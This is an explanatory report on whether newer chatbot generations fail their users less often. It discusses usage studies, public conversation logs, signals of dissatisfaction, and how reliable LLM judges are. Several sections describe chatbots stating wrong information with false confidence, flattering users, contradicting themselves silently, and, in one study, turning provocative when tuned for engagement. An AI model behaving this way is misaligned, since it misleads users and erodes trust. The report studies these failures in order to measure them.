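# Whether more capable chatbots fail their users less often

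## What it means for a chatbot to fail a user

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a person in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on large language models. Developers train these models on a very large body of text, and then on examples and ratings of good answers, until they can reply to almost any request. Each company releases new models several times a year. A model generation is one of these releases, as compared with an earlier release in the same line.

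Companies usually publish test scores when they release a new generation of models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) had a chart near the top showing the new model with the highest score on a software engineering test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported gains over the previous Sonnet model in reasoning, coding and knowledge work, and a lower rate of undesirable behaviours in the company's safety assessments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

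After OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT in December 2026, some users complained about its successors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes one complaint that GPT-6 was "horrendous with its over-summarizations". People who post on Reddit and X about a retired model are a self-selected group, so their complaints don't give a failure rate. But they describe problems, such as over-summarizing, that a coding test doesn't measure. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who built the test *UXBench* from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, say it is unclear whether models that do better on existing tests also give people a better experience.

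### Right on the test, wrong in the conversation

A standard test gives the model a complete question and marks the reply, but users rarely write complete questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much this matters, using 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. The researchers first gave the model each full question fifty times. They then gave the questions to paid participants, who had to chat with the model, in whatever words they liked, before choosing an answer. Only 34% of these conversations went as the test assumes, with the user passing on the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer.

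GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models in the study, got some of the questions right on all fifty attempts, but more than 300 conversations about those questions still ended in a wrong answer. In 36% of them, the model gave the correct answer and the participant chose another. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Most participants in these conversations opened with a related question instead of the original. The related question was often ambiguous and left out a fact needed for the calculation.

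Chang and colleagues also found that the gap between a strong and a weak model shrinks when people use them. Tested alone, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. Its lead was 9 points among participants who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who tried the question themselves first. The two models are not generations of one line, so the result only hints that an improvement between generations can be much smaller for users than on tests. The chatbots did help on balance. With them, participants corrected 54% of the answers they had got wrong alone and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

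The gap was wider in medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios of someone falling ill and asked which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but in about 66% to 73% of cases when they conversed with participants. Participants who used a model named one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better.

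The right answer was lost at two points. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the relevant information. In 7 of those 16, further symptoms came out later, sometimes because the model asked. The participant then had to choose among the conditions the model suggested, an average of 2.21 per conversation, of which about a third were correct. All three models are now old, so the figures are limited evidence about current ones. Their age does not explain the gap between their results alone and with participants, since the same models were given the same scenarios in both cases. Role-play may explain some of the gap, because a person with a real headache knows more about it than a participant can learn from a written scenario.

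The dialogue format can also change what the model produces. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) analyses problems that models solved when asked plainly but got wrong inside a dialogue. Four of the models often gave the result before the working, and the working sometimes led to a different result, without any mention of the discrepancy.

### Capability, errors and failures

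*Capability* is what a model can do when tested on knowledge, reasoning or skill, with a clear task and a checkable answer. If a tester asks for 180 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit and the model returns 356 every time, it has that capability. The test doesn't measure whether a cook who only half-describes a recipe gets the right oven setting.

A *factual error* is a false statement about the world in an answer, such as saying that a museum opens on Mondays when it does not. Inventing a source, such as a book that nobody wrote, also counts.

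A *behavioural failure* is a fault in how the model conducts the exchange. For example, a user asks when to leave for the airport, and the model plans the trip around one of the city's two airports without asking which one the user means. This is a failure even if every sentence in the plan is true. Flattery and answers of the wrong length are also behavioural failures. Developers make a similar distinction, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* covers factuality and collaboration style under separate headings.

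A tester can produce either kind of fault without a user. A *user-facing failure* is a fault in a real interaction that leaves the user misinformed, without help, or with worse help than the request allowed. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a study of logged ChatGPT conversations, mentions a writer who asked for a 50-word summary and received 100 words. The harm is small because the writer can shorten the summary, but the response was still worse than the request allowed.

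A *failed interaction* is a whole conversation in which the user did not reach their goal, whatever the cause. For example, a customer wants a letter that will get a refund, forgets to mention the date of purchase, and gets a letter that the shop can reject. The customer contributed to this failure, and so did the model, which could have asked for the date.

A conversation can include a user-facing failure and still succeed, as it did for the writer with the long summary, and a long conversation can include five such failures and still succeed. A newer model could therefore make far fewer faults per answer while the number of failed conversations hardly changes, if users could have worked around most of the faults it avoids.

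### The confident wrong answer

One very common fault is both a factual error and a behavioural failure. For example, a user asks when the last bus leaves, and the model answers 23:40 when the correct time is 22:55. The time is wrong, and the model gave it without any sign of doubt even though it had no current timetable.

Either fault can occur without the other. If the model had written that the last bus probably leaves around 23:40 but that the user should check the timetable, the time would still have been wrong, but the model would have avoided the behavioural fault, and the user might well have caught the bus. If it had stated 22:55 flatly, with no timetable to go on, the answer would have been right by luck and the behaviour just as bad.

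Potts and Sudhof found the same mixture in real conversations. They used a judge model (a language model that labels other models' answers) to sort failures by cause, including 140 in which the chatbot presented wrong information as certain. The judge attributed 76% of the 140 substantially to both a lack of capability and the conduct of the exchange, 19% mainly to conduct, and 5% mainly to capability. A researcher who allows only one label per failure must assign that 76% to one cause or the other, and the choice can determine whether factual errors look like a large or small part of the problem.

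### One hundred conversations

The overlap also affects what happens when a developer removes one kind of fault. In an invented example, 20 of 100 conversations with an older model fail: 4 through a factual error alone, 6 through both a factual error and a behavioural fault, and 10 through a behavioural fault alone. Half of the failed conversations (4 + 6 = 10) contain a factual error.

If a newer model never made a factual error but was otherwise identical, the 4 conversations that failed only because of a factual error would succeed. The 6 with both faults would still fail because of the behavioural fault, and the other 10 would still fail too. The number of failures would drop from 20 to 16, a reduction of one fifth, even though half of the original 20 included a factual error.

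The arithmetic assumes that in each of the 6 mixed conversations, the behavioural fault alone is enough to make the conversation fail. That is true if the answer was wrong and also addressed a question the user had not asked. It is not true of the bus conversation, where the missing note of doubt does the user no harm once the time is right. If all 6 were like that one, the count would drop to 10. In general it is between 10 and 16, and counting faults is not enough to find the exact number. Someone has to check whether each repaired conversation would have worked.

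Shares can also mislead here. Behavioural faults were present in 16 of the 20 failures (80%) before the change and in all 16 failures afterwards, so their share rose to 100% even though the model's behaviour did not change.

Real data give a rough sense of the proportions. Hong and colleagues had a judge model name the main fault in 1,000 answers that users had received badly, then grouped the labels and had people verify them. Verbosity or repetition accounted for 34.3%, incomplete work for 24.8%, misread intent for 11.5% and factual error for 11.0%. Another 10.1% went under unreliable information. Even if perfect accuracy cured both of the last two groups, 789 of the 1,000 complaints would stand. That figure probably understates the weight of factual errors. Each answer carries one label, so a false statement inside a rambling reply may count only as verbosity. And the sample starts from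 users' reactions: anyone can see that an answer is too long, while a false date passes unnoticed unless the reader already knows the right one. (Potts and Sudhof call failures that draw no open reaction invisible, and found them to be the majority.)

### Three possible answers

The question of whether newer models fail their users less often has three possible answers. The table applies each to the invented conversations, assuming that users bring the same 100 requests to the newer model.

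| | Factual error alone | Both faults | Behavioural fault alone | Failed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Newer model, all failures fall together | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Newer model, factual errors fall and behavioural ones stay | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Newer model, some behaviours get worse | 1 | 2 | 17 | 20 |

If all kinds of failure fall at the same rate, the total shrinks and the mix stays about the same. Better general ability would then be reducing every kind of failure, including failures to recognise that a request is ambiguous. If factual errors fall and behavioural failures don't, the total falls by a smaller proportion than factual errors do, and nearly all the remaining failures are behavioural. The evidence for this second pattern has to be a flat count of behavioural failures from one generation to the next, because their share would rise even if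 their count were falling, as long as factual errors fell faster.

The possibility that some behaviours get worse is the easiest to miss. In the last row of the table, the total is unchanged, but conversations with a factual error fell from 10 to 3 and those with a behavioural fault rose from 16 to 19. The behavioural column can also hide opposing changes. A newer model might guess at unclear requests less often but write overlong answers more often, and the two changes could cancel out. Researchers need to count each behaviour separately to detect this. The answer may also differ by behaviour, with flattery staying level while misread requests become rare.

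Comparing how often different models fail requires holding the requests constant. People bring harder tasks to a model they believe is better, and Hong and colleagues suggest that users' expectations may rise too. The failure rate in live use could therefore stay flat even if the model has improved. Replay, which gives a newer model the requests that users sent to an older one, avoids the problem of harder tasks.

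### The model generations

The evidence covers about four years of models. Potts and Sudhof studied conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hong and colleagues compared GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7, and Gemini 2.5 to 3.1. The newest entries come from OpenAI's release list and Anthropic's *Announcements*.

| Line | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
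| GPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3.5, in the first ChatGPT | November 2022 |
| | GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| | GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| | GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | November and December 2025 |
| | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | 2026 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 |
| | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | September and November 2025 |
| | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 2026 |
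| | Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 |
| | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 |
| | Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 |
| Gemini (Google) | 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 2025 |
| | 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 2025 to 2026 |

A model sometimes reaches most users after its release date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and began rolling out GPT-6 worldwide in ChatGPT on 7 October.

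## Finding failures in real conversations

To count failures, researchers need records of what people asked chatbots and how the chatbots answered. They can use conversations that users agreed to make public, a company's own logs, sites where visitors vote for the better of two answers, or surveys. Each source leaves out some people or some failures.

A survey can reach people whose conversations never become public, but respondents can report only the failures they noticed and remember, so someone who still believes a false date won't report it. Hong and colleagues add that standard user-experience questionnaires are poorly suited to capturing how a conversation changes from one message to the next.

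On a voting site such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The votes rank the models, but both answers may be wrong. Visitors also behave differently from ordinary users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared Arena conversations with conversations from a free chatbot. The Arena's visitors had come to evaluate models, and their conversations were shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. Potts and Sudhof avoided such conversations because they put the user in the role of an evaluator, sometimes a hostile one.

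A company's own logs can include the newest models, the time of every message and each click on a like or dislike button. Hong and colleagues had all of this for conversations from January to March 2026. But outsiders see only what the company releases. The users in this study had joined an opt-in programme and all used one Chinese assistant, for small talk and role-play as well as questions.

Anyone can re-examine a public log, which is why much of the research on failures uses one. Two large collections are WildChat and ShareChat.

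### WildChat and ShareChat

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free access to two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice to have their conversations collected and published. Between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024, the researchers gathered 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

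The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so Zhao and colleagues think most users probably had some connection with information technology. Links on Reddit brought in more people from particular Reddit communities. Anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site with accounts; at least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic. WildChat probably includes few people with little interest in computers and few with confidential work, who had a good reason to refuse consent.

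Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *ShareChat* from conversations that users had already made public. Most chatbots let users create public links to their conversations. The researchers searched the Internet Archive for these links and retrieved 142,808 conversations with five services. The users weren't writing for a research project, so they had no reason to behave differently for researchers. But they chose which conversations to share. Yan and colleagues expect them to have favoured ones they found appropriate or valuable, which would leave out many ordinary failures. Others may have shared failures, since people also share answers to complain about them, as Hong and colleagues note.

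| | WildChat | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 142,808 |
| Period | April 2023 to 1 May 2024 | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Chatbots | GPT-3.5 (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | ChatGPT (72%), Perplexity (12%), Grok (10%), Gemini (5%), Claude (0.7%) |
| Average number of exchanges | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| English | 53% of turns | 62% of conversations |
| Largest group of requests | Help with writing (62%) | Seeking information (40%) |

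The share of requests for factual information, shown in the last row, affects any count of factual errors. In a sample of English WildChat conversations, only 6.3% opened with such a request. The two teams defined their categories differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a chatbot has fewer chances to get a date wrong when most people want a story or a cover letter, so the same model could have a lower rate of factual errors in WildChat than in ShareChat.

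The success rates also look very different. In ShareChat, a judge model found that ChatGPT fully met 83% of users' goals, whereas the judge that Potts and Sudhof used found some failure in 63% of their WildChat conversations. The difference may come partly from ShareChat users choosing what to publish, the newer models in ShareChat, the different judges, and the different questions the judges were asked. The published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

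Neither collection is very useful for comparing the latest generations directly. WildChat's original release stops before GPT-4o, though its maintainers have since added conversations up to at least July 2025. ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations end in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, and its 946 Claude conversations have no dates.

### Signals that something went wrong

Nobody can read a million conversations, so researchers look for signs of trouble in what users do. The plainest sign is a click on the dislike button. Hong and colleagues argue that people who click it usually mean it, because clicking does almost nothing to get their task done. But they found only 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions, or 0.16%, so they studied what users did just before and after a dislike to work out rules for finding dissatisfaction elsewhere.

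| Signal | What the user does | Count in 40,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Sends almost the same request again | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | Sends the request again in different words | 4,773 |
| Skim | Writes again very soon after a long answer | 756 |
| Complain | Objects to the answer | 199 |
| Dismiss | Brushes the answer aside | 187 |
| Dislike | Clicks the dislike button | 65 |

Repeated and rephrased requests make up 93% of these signals. Complaints, dismissals and dislikes together number 451, less than 3%. An estimate of how often this assistant disappoints people therefore depends almost entirely on what a repeated or rephrased request means.

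Hong and colleagues find repeats by comparing the wording of a request with the one before it, but a repeat does not always mean the chatbot failed. Someone whose question got a useless answer may well paste it in again. But someone translating a letter paragraph by paragraph also sends the same instruction each time, and someone who liked the first birthday poem may ask for another. A user may also resend a request to correct their own typing error. The rule may also miss failures when a user gives up on the original wording and explains the problem afresh. A language model checks the matches and can remove some false alarms, but it can use only what is in the conversation. The 10,337 repeats are therefore good places to look for failures but do not show how many there were.

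The Skim rule uses timing. If *T* is the number of seconds between the answer and the user's next message, and *L* is the length of the answer, the rule flags the answer when

*T* / *L* < 0.15 and *T* < 30.

Suppose *L* is in characters, the unit Hong and colleagues use for average answer lengths. A reply to a 100-character answer then triggers the rule if it comes within 15 seconds. At 200 characters the limit reaches 30 seconds, and for longer answers only the second condition matters. Answers in their test of user reactions average about 800 characters, so for a typical answer the rule picks out everyone who replies within 30 seconds. These include both users who gave up on a rambling answer and users who found what they needed in the first sentence and moved on to the next question.

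ShareChat gives another reason to be cautious about timing. On average, people take longer to reply to longer answers, until answers reach about 4,000 to 6,000 characters. But the correlation between the length of an individual answer and the time to the next message is close to zero (0.034 for ChatGPT and 0.021 for Grok, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). People may reply late because of a phone call, or quickly because they already had the next question ready.

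Other researchers look at what users write. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to search WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations for expressions of satisfaction, such as thanks, and of dissatisfaction, such as a demand to revise the answer. About 12.8% contained at least one of the two. GPT-4 agreed with human labellers less about dissatisfaction (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about satisfaction (0.69).

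Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 cases from ShareChat and the enlarged WildChat in which a user replied to an answer that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of them, the user either checked the answer, for instance by asking for a source, or challenged it. This isn't a failure rate, since people also question correct answers and sometimes "correct" a chatbot that was right. Biswas and Lin label the other 71.3% of replies as accepting, meaning only that the user went on without a visible objection. These replies can include failures too, because the user may have believed a false answer or looked it up somewhere else.

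A long conversation doesn't prove that the user was satisfied either. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tuned a chatbot to favour messages that were likely to get a reply or keep the conversation going. It tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, perhaps because provoked users write back.

### When the user doesn't react

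All of these signals depend on the user doing something. Potts and Sudhof tried to find failures whether or not the user reacted, by having a judge model label 100,000 English WildChat conversations. They first removed explicit and adversarial conversations, and those in which the chatbot refused immediately and nothing substantive followed.

Potts and Sudhof call a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the chatbot, showing frustration or repeating the request. A failure is invisible if the user gave no sign of a problem, and a mixed conversation contains both kinds. Of the 62,557 conversations that failed, 7,632 (12%) had only visible failures, 49,368 (79%) had only invisible ones and 5,557 (9%) were mixed. They conclude that a monitoring system that relies on complaints and corrections would catch only 12% of failures. Such a system could also flag the mixed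 conversations, since those users objected to something. It might therefore catch up to 21% of failed conversations, but would miss part of what went wrong in some of them.

A larger qualification to the 79% is that the user wrote only one message in 63% of the sampled conversations (a different figure from the 63% that failed). A user who never writes again can't object in the log, so a failure in one of these conversations is invisible almost by definition. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share of failures dropped from 79% to 50%.

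They say that single-turn conversations don't account for most of the invisible failures, but their own figures imply otherwise. If half of the failures in multi-turn conversations are invisible, the other half are visible or mixed. The whole sample contains only 13,189 visible and mixed failures, so multi-turn conversations can contain at most about 13,200 invisible ones. That leaves at least 36,000, or 73% of all the invisible failures, in conversations where the user wrote only once. The 50% rate in multi-turn conversations better indicates how often people let a failure pass when they had a chance to object, and it is still a large share.

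The most common pattern of failure that Potts and Sudhof find is what they call the walkaway, a conversation that stops without resolution and without a complaint. They write in their definition that "the absence of a signal IS the signal", but they also tell the judge to look for a final answer that doesn't fully meet the user's need. The judge needs that second condition because someone who asks for a synonym, gets a good one and closes the window is as silent as someone who gets a bad one and gives up.

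In this sample, stopping after one answer was apparently not evidence of failure, because failed conversations were no more likely than successful ones to end there. If hardly any of the single-turn failures were labelled visible or mixed, about 36,200 of the 62,557 failed conversations (58%) were single-turn, compared with 63% of the whole sample. This calculation relies on the judge's decisions about which conversations failed, and those may be wrong.

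The end of a conversation is easier to interpret when the user has complained first. Hong and colleagues examined 2,000 complaints and found that over 83% of the conversations stopped immediately after the assistant's poor attempt to fix the problem. These users had already made clear that they hadn't got what they wanted, so they probably didn't leave because they were satisfied.

Some users who seem to leave may start again in a new chat. Zhao and colleagues pieced conversations together partly by matching the earlier messages sent with each new request, so if a user opened a new chat and asked the same question, the log would show two conversations, the first ending quietly. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses and browser details, which researchers could use to look for the same request from the same person a few minutes later. This would help separate users who left satisfied from those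 who tried again, but not from those who gave up or believed a wrong answer.

### Fewer complaints or fewer errors

The number of complaints about a model depends on how often it fails and on how often users notice a failure and say so:

complaints = failures × share of failures that users object to.

Users may complain less about a newer model because it fails less often or because its failures are harder to spot. Complaints alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

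The second factor varies greatly between kinds of failure. In Potts and Sudhof's data, visible failures are most strongly associated with software development. Faulty code often fails when the user runs it, while nothing similar alerts a user to a false date. Many of the users in software development are also experts.

Chatbots often give users little to check an answer against. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because their detector for appeals to authority was right in only 67% of cases in a small audit, and the published conversations have lost some of the links that users saw. Even after correcting for the detector's mistakes, answers that appeal to authority outnumber those with a web address by about 16 to 1.

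An invented example shows how this can distort a comparison between generations. Suppose an older model makes 100 factual errors and gives 100 overlong answers, and a newer model halves both. Users object to 60% of the overlong answers from either model. They object to 20% of the older model's factual errors but only 10% of the newer model's, because its errors are more plausible.

| | Older model: failures | Older model: complaints | Newer model: failures | Newer model: complaints |
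|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 100 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| Overlong answers | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

Complaints about factual errors fall by three quarters and complaints about length by half. A researcher who saw only the complaints would conclude that factual errors are falling faster than behavioural failures, when both have fallen at the same rate. If the newer model had made as many factual errors as the older one, complaints about them would still have halved, from 20 to 10.

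Complaints can also rise when a model improves. Biswas and Lin found that users were slightly more likely to check an answer that expressed uncertainty. The odds of checking rather than simply carrying on were about 10% higher, after adjusting for topic, model, answer length and other factors. This association is small and doesn't show that the expressed uncertainty caused the checking. But a chatbot that stopped overstating its confidence might well get more questions from users while misleading fewer of them.

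The mix of users and tasks also affects the count. Biswas and Lin examined conversations with at least five user replies to checkable answers. In a tenth of these conversations, users questioned or disputed the chatbot in about 71% or more of those replies. The share was 14.0% among conversations that opened with a request for technical help and 5.2% among those about writing. A shift towards programming problems could therefore raise the number of objections by itself.

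This limits what researchers can learn from a sample of complaints. Hong and colleagues took 4,900 requests from conversations in which the original answer had received explicit negative feedback. Such a sample is good for testing whether a newer model would avoid the faults that users disliked, but it contains few of the errors that users believed, so it can't show whether those have become rarer. To find out, researchers have to choose conversations without regard to the user's reaction, as Potts and Sudhof did within the limits of their filters. Another person or a judge model then has to decide whether each answer was good enough, because researchers can't rely on the user to point out failures.

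## Labelling failures and correcting for the judge's mistakes

Reading 100,000 conversations at five minutes each would take one person more than 8,000 hours, and five minutes is often not enough. Potts and Sudhof note that reviewing a single conversation thoroughly can require extensive research, because users ask for help with complex code, switch between languages and assume a deep knowledge of pop culture. They therefore used judge models to label failures. A failure rate from such a study is calculated from the judge's labels, including the wrong ones.

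### From signals to failures

Potts and Sudhof label conversations in two stages. First, judge models tag a conversation turn by turn, using a fixed list of 50 signals about the chatbot and 13 about the user. Some tags only describe an answer, for instance that it cites a source or asks a clarifying question. Others are already judgments, such as factual error, false confidence or missed intent. The user signals include correcting the chatbot, repeating a request and abandoning the thread.

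In the second stage, a judge model reads the report of signals but not the conversation. It assigns a failure status (none, visible, invisible or mixed) and decides which of eight patterns, called archetypes, the conversation fits. One conversation can fit several. The table also gives the kappa between two judges for each archetype, first when both read only the signals and then when both read only the conversation.

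| Archetype | What happens | Kappa, signals | Kappa, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The chatbot presents wrong information as certain, and the user accepts it | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Silent mismatch | The answer is plausible but serves a different goal from the user's, and nobody remarks on it | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's original goal, gradually or all at once | 0.32 | 0.28 |
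| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting and keeps getting much the same answer | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot contradicts its own earlier statement without acknowledging the change | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Walkaway | The conversation stops with the goal unmet and no complaint | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Partial recovery | Something clearly goes wrong, and the correction fixes only part of it | 0.43 | 0.28 |
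| Mystery failure | The user doesn't reach the goal, and no other archetype explains why | 0.84 | 0.44 |

In one WildChat conversation, a user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT answered Baltimore. When the user asked for numbers, it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. The user asked again which city had the most homicides, and it answered Chicago without mentioning its earlier answer. The judge tagged false confidence and self-contradiction, so the conversation counted as both a confidence trap and a contradiction unravel.

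The archetypes don't cleanly separate factual errors from behavioural failures. A confidence trap always involves a false statement, and a contradiction usually does, since two incompatible claims can't both be true. The other six describe how the exchange went, whether or not the answers were accurate. The individual signals are therefore needed to tell whether factual errors are falling.

### Agreement between judges

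The formula for kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two judges each randomly label 80% of conversations as successes, they will agree on 68% of them. At that success rate, a raw agreement of 68% gives a kappa of zero.

Potts and Sudhof measured agreement on failure status under three conditions. The last two columns below cover only the simplest question, whether the conversation failed at all, which determines the failure rate.

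| What the judges read | Kappa, failure status overall | Kappa, failed or not | Same answer on failed or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals only | 0.84 | 0.85 | 93% |
| Conversation only | 0.62 | 0.42 | 78% |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.73 | 88% |

Both judges read the same pooled report, so their 0.84 agreement is a weaker reason to prefer signals than it looks. If the first stage had tagged a true statement as a factual error, both judges would have seen the tag and might well have called the conversation a failure. Their agreement shows that the second stage is repeatable, but it doesn't account for disagreement in the first stage, where kappa averaged only 0.47 across the chatbot signals.

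Judges who read the conversations themselves are closer to two independent readers, and they disagreed on whether a conversation had failed in 22% of cases. Two judges who disagree that often could report failure rates up to 22 percentage points apart. On the walkaway label, they agreed only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. With two judges, those two figures are possible together only if one applied the label to more than half of the conversations and the other to fewer than half, so the label depended largely on the judge.

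High agreement between judges would not show that their labels are correct either, because judges can make the same mistake. Developers train language models on similar text by similar methods, and two models that have learned the same error will both pass an answer that repeats it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shows how far this can go. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine judges on 1,000 items with known labels. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on less than one item. They were all wrong on 51. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation:

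effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent.

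Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the two agreed with each other more than with human labels. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used judges from five model families to score emotional support, where no answer key exists. The judges agreed with one another much more than with people. Their pooled scores reached a correlation of about 0.84, but their correlation with human ratings of real support conversations was only about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Huang and colleagues reply that people also disagree about such conversations,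 with a correlation of around 0.45 between raters, so human ratings are a poor standard for testing the judges. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't make the judges' agreement with one another evidence that they are right.

Potts and Sudhof checked the labels in the first version of their paper. Each of them read 100 conversations alongside the judge's analysis, and they report that the judge often caught problems they were prone to overlook. But reading the analysis at the same time makes it harder to form an independent opinion. They also had Claude Opus 4.6 review 1,044 conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had labelled as failures, and it confirmed 93% of them. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may make the same errors. More importantly, the review covered only conversations already labelled as failures, so it couldn't find failures that the first judge had missed. If one in ten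 of the conversations the first judge passed were really failures, the true failure rate would have been about 25%, rather than the 18% in the paper.

### The same source, 18% or 63%

The first version of Potts and Sudhof's paper reported that 18% of WildChat conversations failed, and the later version reported 63%. The conversations came from the same period and used the same older models, so the chatbots had not become worse.

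| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 168,563 | 100,000 |
| Signals | 28 | 63 |
| What counts as a failure | A tag for goal failure | Any status other than "none" |
| How archetypes are assigned | Fixed rules applied to the tags | A judge reads the signals and definitions |
| Failure rate | 18% | 63% |
| Invisible share of failures | 78% | 79% |

The labels changed far more than the samples did. The two samples differ in size but are otherwise fairly similar, since both went through the same filters and contain about the same share of single-message conversations.

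In the first version, a conversation failed only if the judge tagged it with goal failure, and Potts and Sudhof had designed the tagging to miss doubtful signals rather than report false ones. The same judge also graded each conversation's quality. It graded 16% as poor or critical, but 37% fell short of "good", because many users had reached their goal with some trouble, such as getting code in outdated syntax. Under the later instructions, the status "none" typically goes with a grade of good. Much of the 37% would then probably count as failure, which already doubles the first figure. The longer list of signals may account for some of the rest, since reports of assumptions, omissions and unrequested extras give the judge more reasons to find a failure.

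The definitions of the archetypes also changed. In the first version, a fixed rule classified any invisible failure tagged with a factual error as silent mismatch. The later definition is about answering the wrong question, so a plain factual error no longer qualifies. The silent-mismatch rates of the two versions therefore measure different things.

The choice of judge affects the labels even when the protocol is the same. When Potts and Sudhof repeated the first procedure on 2,000 conversations using other models as judges, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a mix of archetypes similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but GPT-5.2 used fewer tags and left many more failures in the mystery category.

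The 18% and 63% figures measure different things about the same chatbot, so neither is simply the correct one. But a researcher who took the first figure for an older model and measured a newer one with the later protocol could conclude that failures had more than tripled when nothing had changed. To compare two generations, researchers therefore have to label both sets of conversations again with the same instructions and the same version of the same judge.

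### How well judges predict users' reactions

For UXBench, Hong and colleagues tested 26 models as judges by asking them to distinguish 1,000 answers that users had reacted to well from 1,000 that users had reacted to badly. All 26 over-rated the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall accuracy, 75.3%, but it correctly identified 89.1% of the good answers and only 61.5% of the bad ones. At the other extreme, DeepSeek V3 correctly identified 99.7% of the good answers and 11.6% of the bad ones.

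Hong and colleagues also trained a reward model on about 17,000 users' reactions. It caught 72.4% of the bad answers and passed 82.1% of the good ones. It was more accurate overall than any of the 26, but it rejected more good answers than Claude Opus 4.7 did. Judges make mistakes partly because the task is hard. Three customer service experts, who each judged 50 cases, got 66% to 74% right, though they caught 72% to 76% of the bad answers. Users sometimes dislike an answer for reasons that an outsider can't see. A judge would also lose a point in this test for rejecting a false answer that the user liked.

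More detailed grading made the judges worse at finding bad answers. With Likert scales of four to seven steps, three of the strongest models caught 43% to 59% of the bad answers. With rubrics, which score several qualities separately, they caught 20% to 42%. More reasoning helped. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 50.3% at a low reasoning setting and 61.5% at a high one. Researchers could therefore change a judge's failure rate by changing the grading format or the reasoning setting.

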